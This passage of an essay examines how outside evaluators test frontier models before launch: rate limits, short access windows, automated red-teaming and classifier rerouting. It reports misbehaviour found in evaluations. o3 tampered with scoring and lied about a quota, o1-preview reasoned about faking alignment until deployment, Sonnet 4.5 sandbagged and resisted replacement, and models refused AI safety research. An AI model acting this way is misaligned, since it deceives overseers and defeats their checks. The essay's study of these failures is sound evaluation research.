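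The figures for automated testing overstate how much it reveals if the program repeats prompts. Suppose it sends 30 prompts 100 times each, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the total number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is the correlation. Here the divisor is 50.5, so the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information about the general failure rate as 59 independent ones. Repeats help measure how reliably one attack works, but a tester who wants the general rate needs many different prompts.

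The rule of three also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Attackers look for prompts that work, so 30 failed attempts by a skilled jailbreaker may be more reassuring than 3,000 naive requests.

### A rate limit and 228 tasks

Agent tests use far more of a developer's capacity than short conversations, because the scaffold sends the model a growing history of the task at every step. Suppose a tester runs each of 228 agent tasks six times, for a total of 1,368 runs. At an average of 2 million tokens per run, the tests use about 2.74 billion tokens. Suppose also that the developer allows 1 million tokens a minute, split equally among the testers who share this allowance. All of these figures are illustrative.

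| Testers sharing the limit | Time to finish all 1,368 runs | Runs finished in two days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 days | 1,368 |
| 4 | 7.6 days | 360 |
| 10 | 19 days | 144 |

The times assume that the program runs overnight and always uses its full share of the allowance. The team in the earlier ten-day schedule had two days for its full runs. It would just finish them if it had the allowance to itself. If it shared the allowance with three other testers, it could run every task once and repeat 132 of them. With nine others, it couldn't run every task even once.

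The average score would still be fairly precise after the four-way split, since even a single run of all 228 tasks gives a standard error of at most 3.3 points. But the tester would learn much less about individual tasks. If the model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, the tester has a 70% chance of seeing no success in a single run, but only a 12% chance in six runs. In a test for dangerous abilities, one success on one hard task may be the most important result, and the shared limit makes the tester more likely to miss it.

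Elicitation and debugging use the same token allowance as the final evaluation runs, so a team that spends two days improving its scaffold has less time and fewer tokens left for those runs.

### What people can't do by hand, and what they do better

Running long agent tasks by hand is impractical. If each of the 1,368 runs took 100 steps and a person needed a minute to carry out each step and paste in the result, the suite would occupy one full-time worker for 57 weeks. Repeated sampling by hand is possible only on a small scale. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* (2023) lists automated sampling among the kinds of access researchers may need, and Harrington and Vermeulen add that evaluators often also need higher rate limits, which can be expensive.

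In an automated attack search, a program writes a prompt, scores the model's reply, alters the prompt and tries again. A search that needs thousands of attempts isn't feasible on a chat page. But Longpre and colleagues cite a method for jailbreaking a model "in twenty queries", and a person could copy that many prompts across by hand. Gray Swan's Proving Ground rule would seem to allow this, while the DEF CON rule would not.

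*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges in Crucible, an online hacking range for AI models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, yet only 5.2% of users, or about 87 people, used automation. Automation did best on challenges that called for systematic exploration or pattern matching. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were often 5.2 times faster than automated ones.

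The 22-point gap probably overstates the effect of automation itself. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write an attack program may have been better at the challenges anyway. They may also have automated the challenges that suited automation. The speed figure has a similar problem because it leaves out everyone who tried by hand and failed. Assigning people of similar skill to one method or the other would be a fairer test.

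A person can follow up strange answers, as in the earlier cases, and can also invent a kind of attack that nobody has programmed. A program can then measure how often the attack works, but testers who have only a chat page have to leave that measurement to the developer, as GPT-4o's red teamers did.

### Do the developers' reasons hold up?

Developers seldom explain these limits in public, so most of their reasons have to be inferred from contracts and policies. The most obvious reason is to prevent misuse. Harrington and Vermeulen note that safety researchers and attackers look the same to a developer, since both try to get forbidden content out of the model. That is a good reason for limits on a public API, where a stranger can open an account, but a much weaker one before launch, when the developer has chosen the testers and signed a contract with each of them.

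Developers have relaxed their controls even for large groups of testers. At DEF CON in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere supplied APIs that had high rate limits and would not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The 2,244 participants worked on secured laptops under rules for disclosing what they found.

Copying is a more serious worry. Training an imitation takes many examples of the original model's output, and 2.74 billion tokens of agent transcripts would be valuable for that, so a cap does reduce the risk. But OpenAI's terms for o3-mini addressed copying directly by prohibiting distillation and letting the company inspect the traffic. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's top layer from its logits, the raw scores behind its choice of each token. A developer could withhold those scores and still allow thousands of ordinary replies.

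Developers insist on confidentiality to prevent leaks about an unreleased model's abilities, but limits on automation do little to help, because a tester can learn the most newsworthy facts in a single conversation. Sixty-five red teamers with a phone app are also harder to keep from talking than five evaluators with an API. Automated runs leave many transcripts on the tester's computers, but a developer can set rules for storing them. OpenAI says it applies security controls to outside testers' access and updates them as models become more capable.

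The best argument for a cap is computing cost. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the 228-task exercise would cost about $13,700, a small sum for a frontier developer. Capacity may be harder to find than money, because the company has to reserve machines for a model that brings in no revenue yet, and several testers want to use them in the same few days. The company could reasonably make testers queue, give each a fixed allowance or charge them for extra use.

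None of this justifies banning automation altogether. An automated test with 3,000 short conversations of 2,000 tokens each uses 6 million tokens, as many as three of the 1,368 agent runs.

### Shared endpoints in 2026

By July 2026, limits on automated testing were a common complaint. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single rate-limited API endpoint (the address their programs send requests to) with other testers. They soon hit the rate limit and can't run large or thorough evaluations before launch. Some testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

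Axios doesn't name those testers, the developers or the models, so nobody can check the complaint against a particular launch. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows, limited API access and expensive benchmarks. If he is right, it may also explain the anonymity, since the testers who know most about the restrictions could lose access by describing them.

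Higher limits would not remove every obstacle. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. The price of a single flaw would be several times the computing bill in the 228-task example.

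### Claude Fable 5 and the rerouted prompts

Testers could send automated prompts to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, but the model didn't always answer them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic used classifiers to screen every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. In the API, flagged prompts were refused, and testers could choose to retry them on Opus 4.8.

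Someone testing by hand might notice a change in the answers when Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8, but a program would miss it unless its author had planned for it. In Claude Code, the Anthropic programming tool that some evaluators used as a scaffold, the switch appeared only in a separate log event. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

Vals AI, which runs benchmarks of economically useful tasks, published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the two scores were nearly the same, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. If both GPQA figures come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied the right answer to about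 38% of the questions.

More samples would not help here. The standard error measures how far a result may stray by chance, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. But when another model answers the hard questions, or no model does, the result is biased, and repeating the suite a thousand times would make it more precise without reducing the bias.

Dropping the flagged tasks also introduces bias. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the 22.8% figure doesn't show how Fable 5 would have done on the whole set.

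Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, tested Fable 5 before its release, and about 8% of tasks still fell back to Opus 4.8. Its score for Fable 5 blended answers from both models. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5, the version without these safeguards, to the public, so these evaluators could not compare the two versions.

The Batch argues that a score from an unguarded version would not settle the matter either, because it would describe a model the public can't use. That is true for a customer choosing a model, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities still needs the classifiers off, for the reasons Stein-Perlman gave in 2024 and also because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. OpenAI has given outside cybersecurity and biology testers model versions both with and without safeguards.

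The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation would not expose its private test questions on those terms. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

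## OpenAI from o1-preview to GPT-5.5: windows from six days to four weeks

Between August 2024 and November 2025, METR evaluated six OpenAI releases in partnership with the company. These evaluations come closest to a comparison of different lead times, because the tester and the developer stayed the same while the length of access varied. The comparison is rough because the models improved, METR changed its methods, and OpenAI told METR more in the later cases. METR takes no payment for this work, though OpenAI and other companies have given it access and free tokens.

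The table covers five of the six releases, plus SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5. It omits o1, for which no access dates seem to be public.

| Model | Access or testing | Launch | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Early version from 26 August 2024, o1-preview from 3 September, testing ended 9 September | 12 September 2024 | Early version, then o1-preview |
| GPT-4.5 | 7 days | 27 February 2025 | Earlier checkpoint |
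| o3 and o4-mini | 15 days, or "three weeks" | 16 April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5 | From 10 July 2025, interim report on 1 August | 7 August 2025 | The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | From 4 November 2025, draft report on 14 November | 19 November 2025 | Early checkpoint, then the intended final one |
| GPT-5.5 (SecureBio) | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Two pre-release checkpoints |

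### Six days with o1-preview

According to the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, a smaller and faster model (OpenAI, 2024), METR got an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. The table by miclchen lists six days for o1-preview, which is right for o1-preview itself but leaves out the eight days METR had already had with the early version.

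METR needed the practice because OpenAI had trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, and they did badly in an ordinary scaffold. They seemed to struggle to use tools and respond to the results, and o1-preview scored below public models. But they were better than public models at writing a piece of code in one step, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections. METR therefore adapted its scaffold to these strengths, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step and by using the o1 models to advise other models. The adapted agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on METR's tasks. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

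That improvement made the result harder to interpret, because if a little work on the scaffold had raised the score so much, more work might have raised it further. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect a fundamental limit of the models. METR expected more computing power at test time, or a small amount of fine-tuning, to improve the results.

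METR also gave the adapted agent seven hard tasks taken from AI research, and it made real progress on two. The best public model did somewhat better, but problems with API speed made the comparison imprecise. A slow API presumably left the agent with fewer steps in the time allowed for each task.

Of METR's evaluations of OpenAI models, this is the one where extra days would most clearly have helped, because METR ran out of time while its approach was working. More information might also have helped, since OpenAI had been running the models in its own scaffolds and could have told METR which ones worked best.

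A short test can still produce a worrying positive result. Apollo Research put o1-preview in situations where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' goals. The model sometimes acted as the developers wanted during what it took to be a test, and wrote that it was doing so to be deployed and pursue its own goal afterwards. Apollo believed that o1-preview could not scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but said this was a subjective judgement and that its tests were not designed to settle the question. It had used basic agents and made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

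### o1 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI launched the full o1 model on 5 December 2024. METR dates its report on o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after that launch and more than three months after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic may have seen the results before then. METR's reports on the other OpenAI models in the table all came out on launch day. The table that miclchen compiled has no entry for either o1 or the upgraded Sonnet, so they add little to a comparison of lead times.

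For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reports that METR had an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran "quick experiments" on its general autonomy and AI research tasks. METR used a scaffold it had optimised for o1. This is an obvious weakness given what happened with o1-preview, because a scaffold built around one model's behaviour may make another model look less capable than it is.

OpenAI partly made up for this by sharing some of its own test results and explaining how to interpret them. GPT-4.5 fell between GPT-4o and o1 in both OpenAI's results and METR's. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 30 minutes. It thought that checking a developer's internal results was a promising approach for outside evaluators.

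That approach suits a short window, because a tester with a week can repeat a sample of the developer's work but not all of it. Agreement between two separately built sets of tests is also better evidence than either set alone. But OpenAI chose which results to share. To be sure that it had not left out unfavorable results, a tester would need to see the full list of tests or pick the sample itself.

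The stakes were also low because OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, and it mostly scored below o1, which was already public, in the company's own tests. OpenAI did no new manual red teaming for this launch, reusing prompts from the red teaming of two other systems. A week may well be enough to confirm that a model is weaker than one already public, but it would be a poor basis for the same confidence about the most capable model yet.

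According to the system card's section on METR's work, testing a model after training is complete supports only limited assurances about safety. This limit applies to tests of any length. The section adds that stronger assurances might require testing during development, checking for sandbagging, or allowing for known gaps in elicitation.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its testing time. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says the time fell from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations, and that testing was less thorough and had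 fewer resources.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, though that figure probably covers the whole GPT-4 testing effort. It quotes a current tester who called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

METR's dates support part of this account. METR had six days with the version of o1-preview that OpenAI gave it in September 2024, and seven with GPT-4.5. But its access was already this short by late 2024, and got longer with o3 and again with GPT-5. The newspaper's account could still be accurate even if some outside testers didn't lose time in 2025, since METR is only one tester and the sources included people inside OpenAI, whose own testing time may have changed differently.

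The newspaper also reported a complaint that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models. It attributed the shorter testing to greater efficiency, including automated tests, and denied compromising on safety.

The reply about automation is reasonable but incomplete. OpenAI's own staff ran automated tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and a final set on the launched model. Software can run a fixed set of tests on each new checkpoint very quickly, but it does less to speed up finding out why an agent failed and building a better one, which METR ran out of time to do with o1-preview.

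OpenAI's own figures are evidence against the claim that checkpoints are essentially the same. The company tested o1-preview on competition hacking challenges, allowing 12 attempts at each. A version it called near-final, which had already been through safety training, solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges, compared with 43.0% for the final version. On professional challenges the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, and neither version solved any at university level. OpenAI described this as a "nontrivial uplift", though it still judged the model's hacking ability to be low risk.

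One example doesn't show that most late checkpoints differ this much, and OpenAI's claim may be true for many models. But an outside tester can't know in advance whether it holds for the model being tested. If that model is close to a danger threshold, a gain of this size after testing ends could push it past that threshold. OpenAI could settle this by running the outside tester's tests on the final version and publishing both scores.

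### How long METR had with o3

OpenAI (2025) says METR's work on o3 and o4-mini spanned 15 days, while METR's report, as quoted by miclchen, says it took "only three weeks". OpenAI may have counted working days, since three weeks contain exactly 15, or it may have counted only the days of access while METR also counted preparation and writing. Neither statement shows which explanation is right. Even if METR had only 15 calendar days, that was about twice as long as it had with GPT-4.5.

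It is also unclear which version METR tested. OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but its description of METR's work mentions only earlier checkpoints. Perhaps the final versions arrived too late for METR to use. As with GPT-4.5, OpenAI shared some internal results and helped METR interpret them.

METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. The models did better than any other public model and exceeded METR's projection from past trends. METR also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of task attempts. One task was to make a computation run faster on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 instead succeeded in tampering with the scoring, for example by changing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time.

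With only three runs of that task, METR would have had about an even chance of seeing no cheating. Its 24 runs also showed that the cheating was concentrated in particular tasks, which is not visible in the overall 1% figure.

Since o3 was willing to tamper with a score to succeed, it might also hide its abilities if that suited its aims, and METR did not have enough access to tell whether it did. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but noted that signs might not appear there. Reliable detection would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning. Apollo Research also suggested looking at the reasoning, after finding that o3 sometimes broke a rule and then lied about it. In one test, o3 raised a computing quota it had been told not to change, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit.

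TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, so more elicitation could have produced better results. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it believed that testing before launch was not enough by itself to manage risk.

### What GPT-5's longer arrangement added

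METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, according to miclchen's table, and OpenAI launched the model 28 days later, on 7 August. That lead time is exactly the 20 business days that the European code of practice specifies for most cases. METR spent only part of it testing. Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about the report, confirms that METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the work took three weeks, which fits those dates.

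METR reached much firmer conclusions than it had with o3, though it called them tentative. It judged GPT-5 unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to significantly mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development, or to survive and spread on its own. It also judged that these conclusions would probably still hold after further improvements, up to a gain as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

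OpenAI let METR read the model's chain of thought in some of the tests. METR used a monitor built on o4-mini to check 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning found that the model sometimes considered whether it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in. It once correctly named the METR task it was working on, but at other times it guessed the wrong organisation. Outputs alone would have given METR much weaker evidence of evaluation awareness, no matter how many days it had.

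Apollo Research also got rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning. In more than 4,600 samples, Apollo found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3, and those actions followed deceptive reasoning. GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated less often in the runs where it acted deceptively, so this awareness may partly explain its better behavior, and its rate of deception in ordinary use could be higher than in tests. But Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, which raises the measured rate.

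OpenAI also gave METR a set of assurances. METR had listed the assumptions on which its conclusions depended, and OpenAI stated what it knew about each. The system card summarises them:

| METR needed to assume that | OpenAI stated that |
|---|---|
| Training had not taught the model to hide relevant information | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
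| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's results | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or tool that drastically improved performance |

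Each of these assurances provides information that testing does not. The last is especially useful to a tester with little time. When METR tested o1-preview, it could not tell how much better its agent might have been with another month of work. A developer that has spent months building such agents can say whether it knows of a large improvement.

The wording leaves OpenAI some room. OpenAI denied only "direct" training pressure, and indirect pressure might also teach a model to disguise its reasoning. It ruled out only "known" techniques with "drastic" effects, so several modest improvements could add up to a large one without making the statement false. The public can't check the exact terms because METR redacted details of the assurances. METR also redacted some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato says that none of the redactions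 affected METR's conclusions.

### Time or information?

The best comparison is between o3 and GPT-5. METR says it spent three weeks on each, while OpenAI says METR spent 15 days on o3 and three weeks on GPT-5, so the difference was at most six days. METR said that sandbagging might be undetectable in o3's outputs, but it judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers significantly. Six more days of the same tests could hardly account for that change.

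METR said the background information OpenAI provided gave it much higher confidence than in previous pre-launch evaluations. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that "increased access", together with better evaluation science, had made the evaluation more meaningful. She may have meant "access" to include time, but she did not mention time specifically.

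Her remark about evaluation science suggests that better information may not explain the whole gain. By August 2025, METR had used its time-horizon method on several models and had seen o3 cheat, so it knew better what to look for. It sorted GPT-5's failures into real and spurious ones and found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and that METR was confident the model could not do. With o1-preview, METR had suspected that most failures were fixable. The improvement may owe as much to METR's experience, or to differences between the models, as to anything OpenAI provided.

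Getting and using the information also took time. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR waited five days for even the most critical answers. With only six days to test GPT-5, METR could have received the same assurances from OpenAI, but would have had little chance to question them or look for evidence against them in the transcripts. It seems that the information produced most of the improvement between o3 and GPT-5, and that METR could use it because it already had around three weeks.

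A longer window would still have left some uncertainty. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, with a 95% range from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. In its later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explains that much of the uncertainty in such estimates comes from the choice of tasks. Running the same tasks for another week would do little to reduce that uncertainty. METR would need more tasks, especially long ones, which it can write before it has access to the model.

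For more dangerous models, METR thought it would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including tests aimed at particular threats and fine-tuning to bring out the model's abilities. Its GPT-5 evaluation had used no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging. METR believed that a capable enough model could have undermined the results, but that doing so undetected was probably far beyond current models. Fine-tuning requires time and the developer's permission, so assurances from OpenAI would not have been enough to make it possible.

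METR's most serious objection was that its access began too late. The risks it was assessing can arise as soon as a developer uses a model internally or somebody steals its weights. If METR had found a significant danger in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model on 10 July. Delaying the launch by two months would have given METR more time to test, but solving this problem would have required access during training, or a margin in METR's conclusions large enough to cover the next model too.

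### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: less time, a narrower question

METR tried to provide such a margin with its next OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, 15 days after METR first got access and, as VentureBeat noted, the day after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. As described earlier, METR was told about a bug late and had only a few of those days to produce the results that counted. It still reached a fairly confident conclusion, partly because it had already judged that a modest improvement on GPT-5 would be safe for the threats it studied. It mainly had to check that the new model was no more than a modest improvement.

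The estimated time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes, in line with past trends, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. To support the estimate, METR tested the model on two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. Three of the five attempts used an early checkpoint, so METR could still use some of the work it did before the final version arrived.

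METR then estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates and starting points. It moved the starting point back 60 days in case OpenAI had a similar model internally that much earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections, a deliberately high estimate, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR concluded that most reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave less than 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying. METR used confidential information from OpenAI to check its assumptions.

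If a forecast like this is reliable, it eases the problem of short lead times, because part of the case for the next model's safety exists before anyone outside has tested it. But it assumes that progress stays on trend. METR acknowledged that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. Someone still has to check whether the new model fits the forecast, and a thorough pre-launch test would matter most if the model's abilities had jumped suddenly.

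The evaluation was also narrower than the one for GPT-5 in other ways. METR did not assess whether the model might sabotage work inside an AI company, as it had for GPT-5. It said it had struggled to decide what such an assessment should cover, and that a convincing one might require working much more closely with the developer. METR read visible reasoning in 81 transcripts, whereas its monitor had checked 789 runs of GPT-5. The monitor flagged seven of the 81 transcripts for sandbagging, and METR's staff judged them all to be false alarms. In earlier trials, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could have missed a real one.

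OpenAI's assurances, however, were broader. The company added that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work and did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. No test of the model could have established either fact, because both concern how OpenAI uses it. Both are also directly relevant to METR's objection that the danger may begin inside the company before launch.

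METR's experiments suggest that a developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for testing. The model's time horizon was under an hour in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI sells to programmers, and much longer in METR's scaffold. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for different kinds of work. A tester that had used Codex to save time would have badly underestimated the model on these tasks, although the two results aren't directly comparable.

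### SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5

METR's list of reports has no entry for GPT-5.5. Its next report on an OpenAI model, in June 2026, was on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR had access to the final checkpoint and the raw chain of thought. The outside evaluation of GPT-5.5 with the clearest dates is SecureBio's, which covered biology.

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI turned off the API's filter for biological content throughout. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. SecureBio's lead time was three weeks, but its testing window was only eight days and closed two weeks before the launch. The gap gave OpenAI time to consider the findings, but the model could also have changed in that time, and SecureBio describes its results as applying to the pre-release versions.

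Eight days were enough for SecureBio to get a clear answer about GPT-5.5's knowledge, using fixed sets of questions that measure expert-level knowledge of biology relevant to biological weapons. GPT-5.5 scored at or near the top of the models compared, and higher than every human expert. Tests like these suit a short window because the questions and the experts' scores exist before access begins, and software can send the questions in a few hours. A high score is informative even if the tester did little elicitation, since better prompting could only have raised it.

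SecureBio also ran agentic tests, in which the model has to carry out a task and not just answer questions. GPT-5.5 did well on these too, but SecureBio found the results less conclusive. The short testing window may be part of the reason, but some biology tasks are hard to score however long the tester has.

Besides SecureBio's biology evaluation of GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists one by US CAISI, and it collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch. Since OpenAI shared the unreleased model with that many organisations, secrecy was probably not the main reason a specialist tester got no more than eight days. Limited computing capacity, limited staff time and pressure to launch are likelier explanations, though OpenAI may also have been more cautious about giving access with the biological filter turned off.

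## Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6: about a week of testing, and an assessment declined

Anthropic gave outside testers about as little time as OpenAI did. According to miclchen's table, METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Anthropic released that model in February 2025, the same month METR had seven days with GPT-4.5. The table below adds the three later Claude launches for which miclchen found published testing times.

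| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access from 22 September |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of red teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
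| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 January, length of access not stated |

In the three later launches, UK AISI and Apollo studied how the model tended to behave more than what it could do. Such tests have their own weakness, which became hard to ignore with Sonnet 4.5.

### Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reproduces summaries that Anthropic says UK AISI and Apollo sent "on fairly short notice". UK AISI had seven days between first access and launch. A paper by Stein and colleagues, which miclchen cites, puts the time for both testers at less than a week.

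UK AISI put Sonnet 4.5 in invented situations where it discovered or was told that it would be replaced. According to a software judge UK AISI built, Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1. When it resisted, it usually gave reasons other than self-preservation, such as doubts about whether the replacement was legitimate, and it often admitted a possible conflict of interest.

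UK AISI saved time by building on an auditing tool that Anthropic had shared before release and on one of Anthropic's existing scenarios. But a tester who uses the developer's tools may also miss the problems the developer misses. UK AISI called its findings early and had taken only first steps to validate them. It warned that the figures could be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

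Apollo found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5 in its tests, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. But it found that Sonnet 4.5 would deliberately underperform when the context included hints that a high score would lead Anthropic to remove the ability being tested.

Both testers also found that Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested. It did so unprompted in 16.6% of UK AISI's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. In Apollo's tests, 58% of runs contained an unambiguous reference to being tested, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. In some of those tests, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it had recognised the test. Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the low deception rate.

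When UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models. It may have been more likely to mention that it suspected a test, rather than better at spotting one.

Anthropic saw the same pattern. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's admission that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Anthropic still thought its evidence of safety was sound. It argued that the scenarios that made the model suspicious would have looked odd to a human too, that many subtler ones raised no suspicion, and that the model behaved much the same in pilot use inside and outside the company. The last argument is the strongest, because in pilot use there is no test to recognise, but it is also the one that UK AISI and Apollo were least able to check in a week.

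### Why a recognised test tells you so little

A tester who studies behaviour wants to know what a model does when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and behaves normally when it doesn't. The tester runs 300 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1%. But only the runs that the model took to be real count as evidence. If it recognised a share a of n runs, the upper bound is roughly

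3/(n(1 − a)).

If it recognised 58% of them, 126 informative runs remain and the bound rises to 2.4%. If it recognised 95%, only 15 remain and the bound is about 18%. If it recognised all of them, the 300 clean runs are compatible with any rate.

If the tester knew which runs the model had recognised as tests, it could set them aside. This is easier when the model writes down its suspicions, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything. The scenarios it doesn't recognise may also differ from the rest, perhaps because they offer less temptation. Running more of the same scenarios helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them.

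A bad result is also hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that when earlier models misbehaved in tests, they may sometimes have recognised that the scenario was fictional and merely played along.

### Opus 4.5 and the refusals Anthropic's staff hadn't reported

UK AISI had slightly longer with Opus 4.5, testing it for eight days and finishing a few days before the launch. Around this time it told Anthropic that, unexpectedly, both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with AI safety research. They sometimes refused on ethical grounds, for example when the work involved making models less aware of tests. In UK AISI's later comparison, Sonnet 4.5 refused in 62% of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 60%.

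According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, no employee had reported that such refusals got in the way of their work, beyond occasionally having to reword a prompt. Anthropic then reproduced the refusals with its own test and tried to reduce them in the next model. On that test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% for the 4.5 models to 14% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic attributes the warning to several recent assessments, so it may not have come from those eight days. The warning is still a good argument for outside testing even when time is short, because Anthropic's staff had used these models far more than UK AISI had, but mostly for other tasks.

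UK AISI could also reuse its method. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which the model is a research assistant at a frontier AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. UK AISI applied the method to Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release Claude snapshot, and also measured whether the models could tell the simulations from real use. Having such a method ready probably made a three-day test of Opus 4.6 feasible.

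### Opus 4.6 in three working days

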